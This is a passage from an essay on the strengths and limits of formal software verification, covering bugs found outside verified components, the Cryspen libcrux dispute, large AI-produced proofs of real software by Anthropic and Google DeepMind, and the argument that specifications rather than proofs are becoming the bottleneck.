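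It found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. On a 64-bit computer, that sum wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write far past the end of that space.

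The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem covers decompression only for files that lean-zip produced, but an attacker would send a file made some other way. The clean result on hostile files is therefore due in good part to the Lean language, which rules out many memory errors in any program, and to whatever lean-zip's other theorems cover.

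A public dispute over verified cryptography began in February 2026. The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, a verified library that includes ML-KEM, a US encryption standard designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), Cryspen stressed the need to be precise about what verification guarantees cover and announced that it was revising its documentation. It also stated that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) disputed this, citing three bugs. By its account, two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM and one was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete.

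The last of these differs from the other cases because it concerns the proof rather than its surroundings. The two bugs in the specification are more typical. They count as bugs "in the verified code" only if the specification is part of that code, a distinction that matters little to users whose messages are at risk.

Both sides can cite this record. The parts of these systems covered by completed, machine-checked proofs have held up very well. The kirancodes.me post gives an earlier example, the CompCert compiler. A large testing campaign published in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimiser. But users run whole systems, including the parts no proof covers. These cases also all come from software, where an engineer can at least look up what a neighbouring component does, which is not possible for a pedestrian.

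### What AI has now proved about real software

Until recently, the main practical objection was that producing a verified system could take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) greatly weakened that objection. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

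The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds random bytes to an entry point, a place where outside data enters the library. Claude turned each test into a theorem that the program exits normally on *every* input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed check. There were 239 entry points, about two per library. Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

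OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

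As stated, the guarantee applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, each running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of how Linux behaves. It does not cover errors caused by interactions between threads, by libraries that a program loads as it runs, or by hardware faults. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, so the file that Claude verified is usually not the file that people run. A library that never crashes can also still be wrong, since a program that always reported an empty document would pass.

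Google DeepMind's result, published the following month, has a much richer specification. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the reference implementation of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol, in its unmodified machine code. They proved, among other things, that somebody who steals a user's keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rely on the specifications and a formal description of the processor, about 26,000 lines in total, which people have to trust.

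That is 250 lines of checked proof for each trusted line, so a reviewer has far less to read. But the 26,000 trusted lines are still a lot to review. If careful reviewers missed one mistake in every 10,000 lines, two or three would remain. Most mistakes would probably make a proof fail or have no effect on security, but one that made the theorem easier to prove would be dangerous.

### Do cheap proofs move the difficulty?

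Many people in the field now think that proving is no longer the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with those tasks. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology and has no commercial interest to defend in the post. Yet hearing that a system is "formally verified" gives him little confidence that it is correct, because people mean different things by the phrase.

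The claim that specification becomes the bottleneck is partly simple arithmetic. Suppose a project needs 10 days for the specification and 90 for the proof. If AI cuts the proof to one day, the specification goes from 10 per cent of the work to 91 per cent, even though it is no harder than before and the whole project has shrunk from 100 days to 11. A bottleneck of this kind is good news. The more worrying claim is that specifications stay as error-prone as before while many more proofs depend on them.

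Some evidence for the worrying version comes from mathematics. Novaknown reports that in October 2026, about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files OpenAI had released with its mathematics papers (13 per cent) did not state the theorem their paper claimed. In mathematics the intended statement already exists in precise language, whereas software starts from requirements in ordinary prose. That leaves more room for error, as GPT-4o's poor record on planning problems showed, though newer models surely do better.

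Another part of Anthropic's project illustrates the gap for a well-understood system. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python and proved that it followed a formal account of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. No proof could show that this account was faithful, so the researchers compared the two interpreters on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. The evidence that the formal account matches CPython therefore comes from testing, as Fetzer would have expected, and the testing worked well. It was possible because anyone can easily run CPython a million times, which nobody can do with a road full of pedestrians.

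*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a correct formal model can still be very hard to prove anything about, because its author chose definitions that do not suit the proof assistant. AI can write such models quickly, and whoever then tries to prove a theorem about them has to work with those definitions.

Proofs that take little time and effort also help people find bad specifications. Tolmach and Klaus observe that writing a formal model forces both people and AI to state their assumptions, which is one reason it turns up so many real bugs. An engineer who can get a proof attempt back in an hour can try a specification, see where it fails, and revise it. The engineer can also ask for a proof that the specification excludes a known disaster. Asking whether the lean-zip theorem ruled out a program that does nothing would have shown at once that it did not.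 This check works only for disasters that somebody has thought of, so it would not have led anyone to include the moon in the model at Thule.

Funding has moved in a similar direction. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its theory teams are designing languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. In the programme's original wording, AI systems "will later be verified" against these. ARIA's *Funded projects* now gives the overall aim as showing that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems, whether purely digital or controlling physical equipment. AI now does the verifying, which is close to the narrower goal that Omohundro defended against Dickson.

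ARIA's open call for funding is in cybersecurity, where AI has already produced proofs about widely used code. Physical equipment will be a harder test. AI agents can model a power station as fast as they model a compression library, but someone has to time the station's valves to find out whether they close as quickly as the model assumes.
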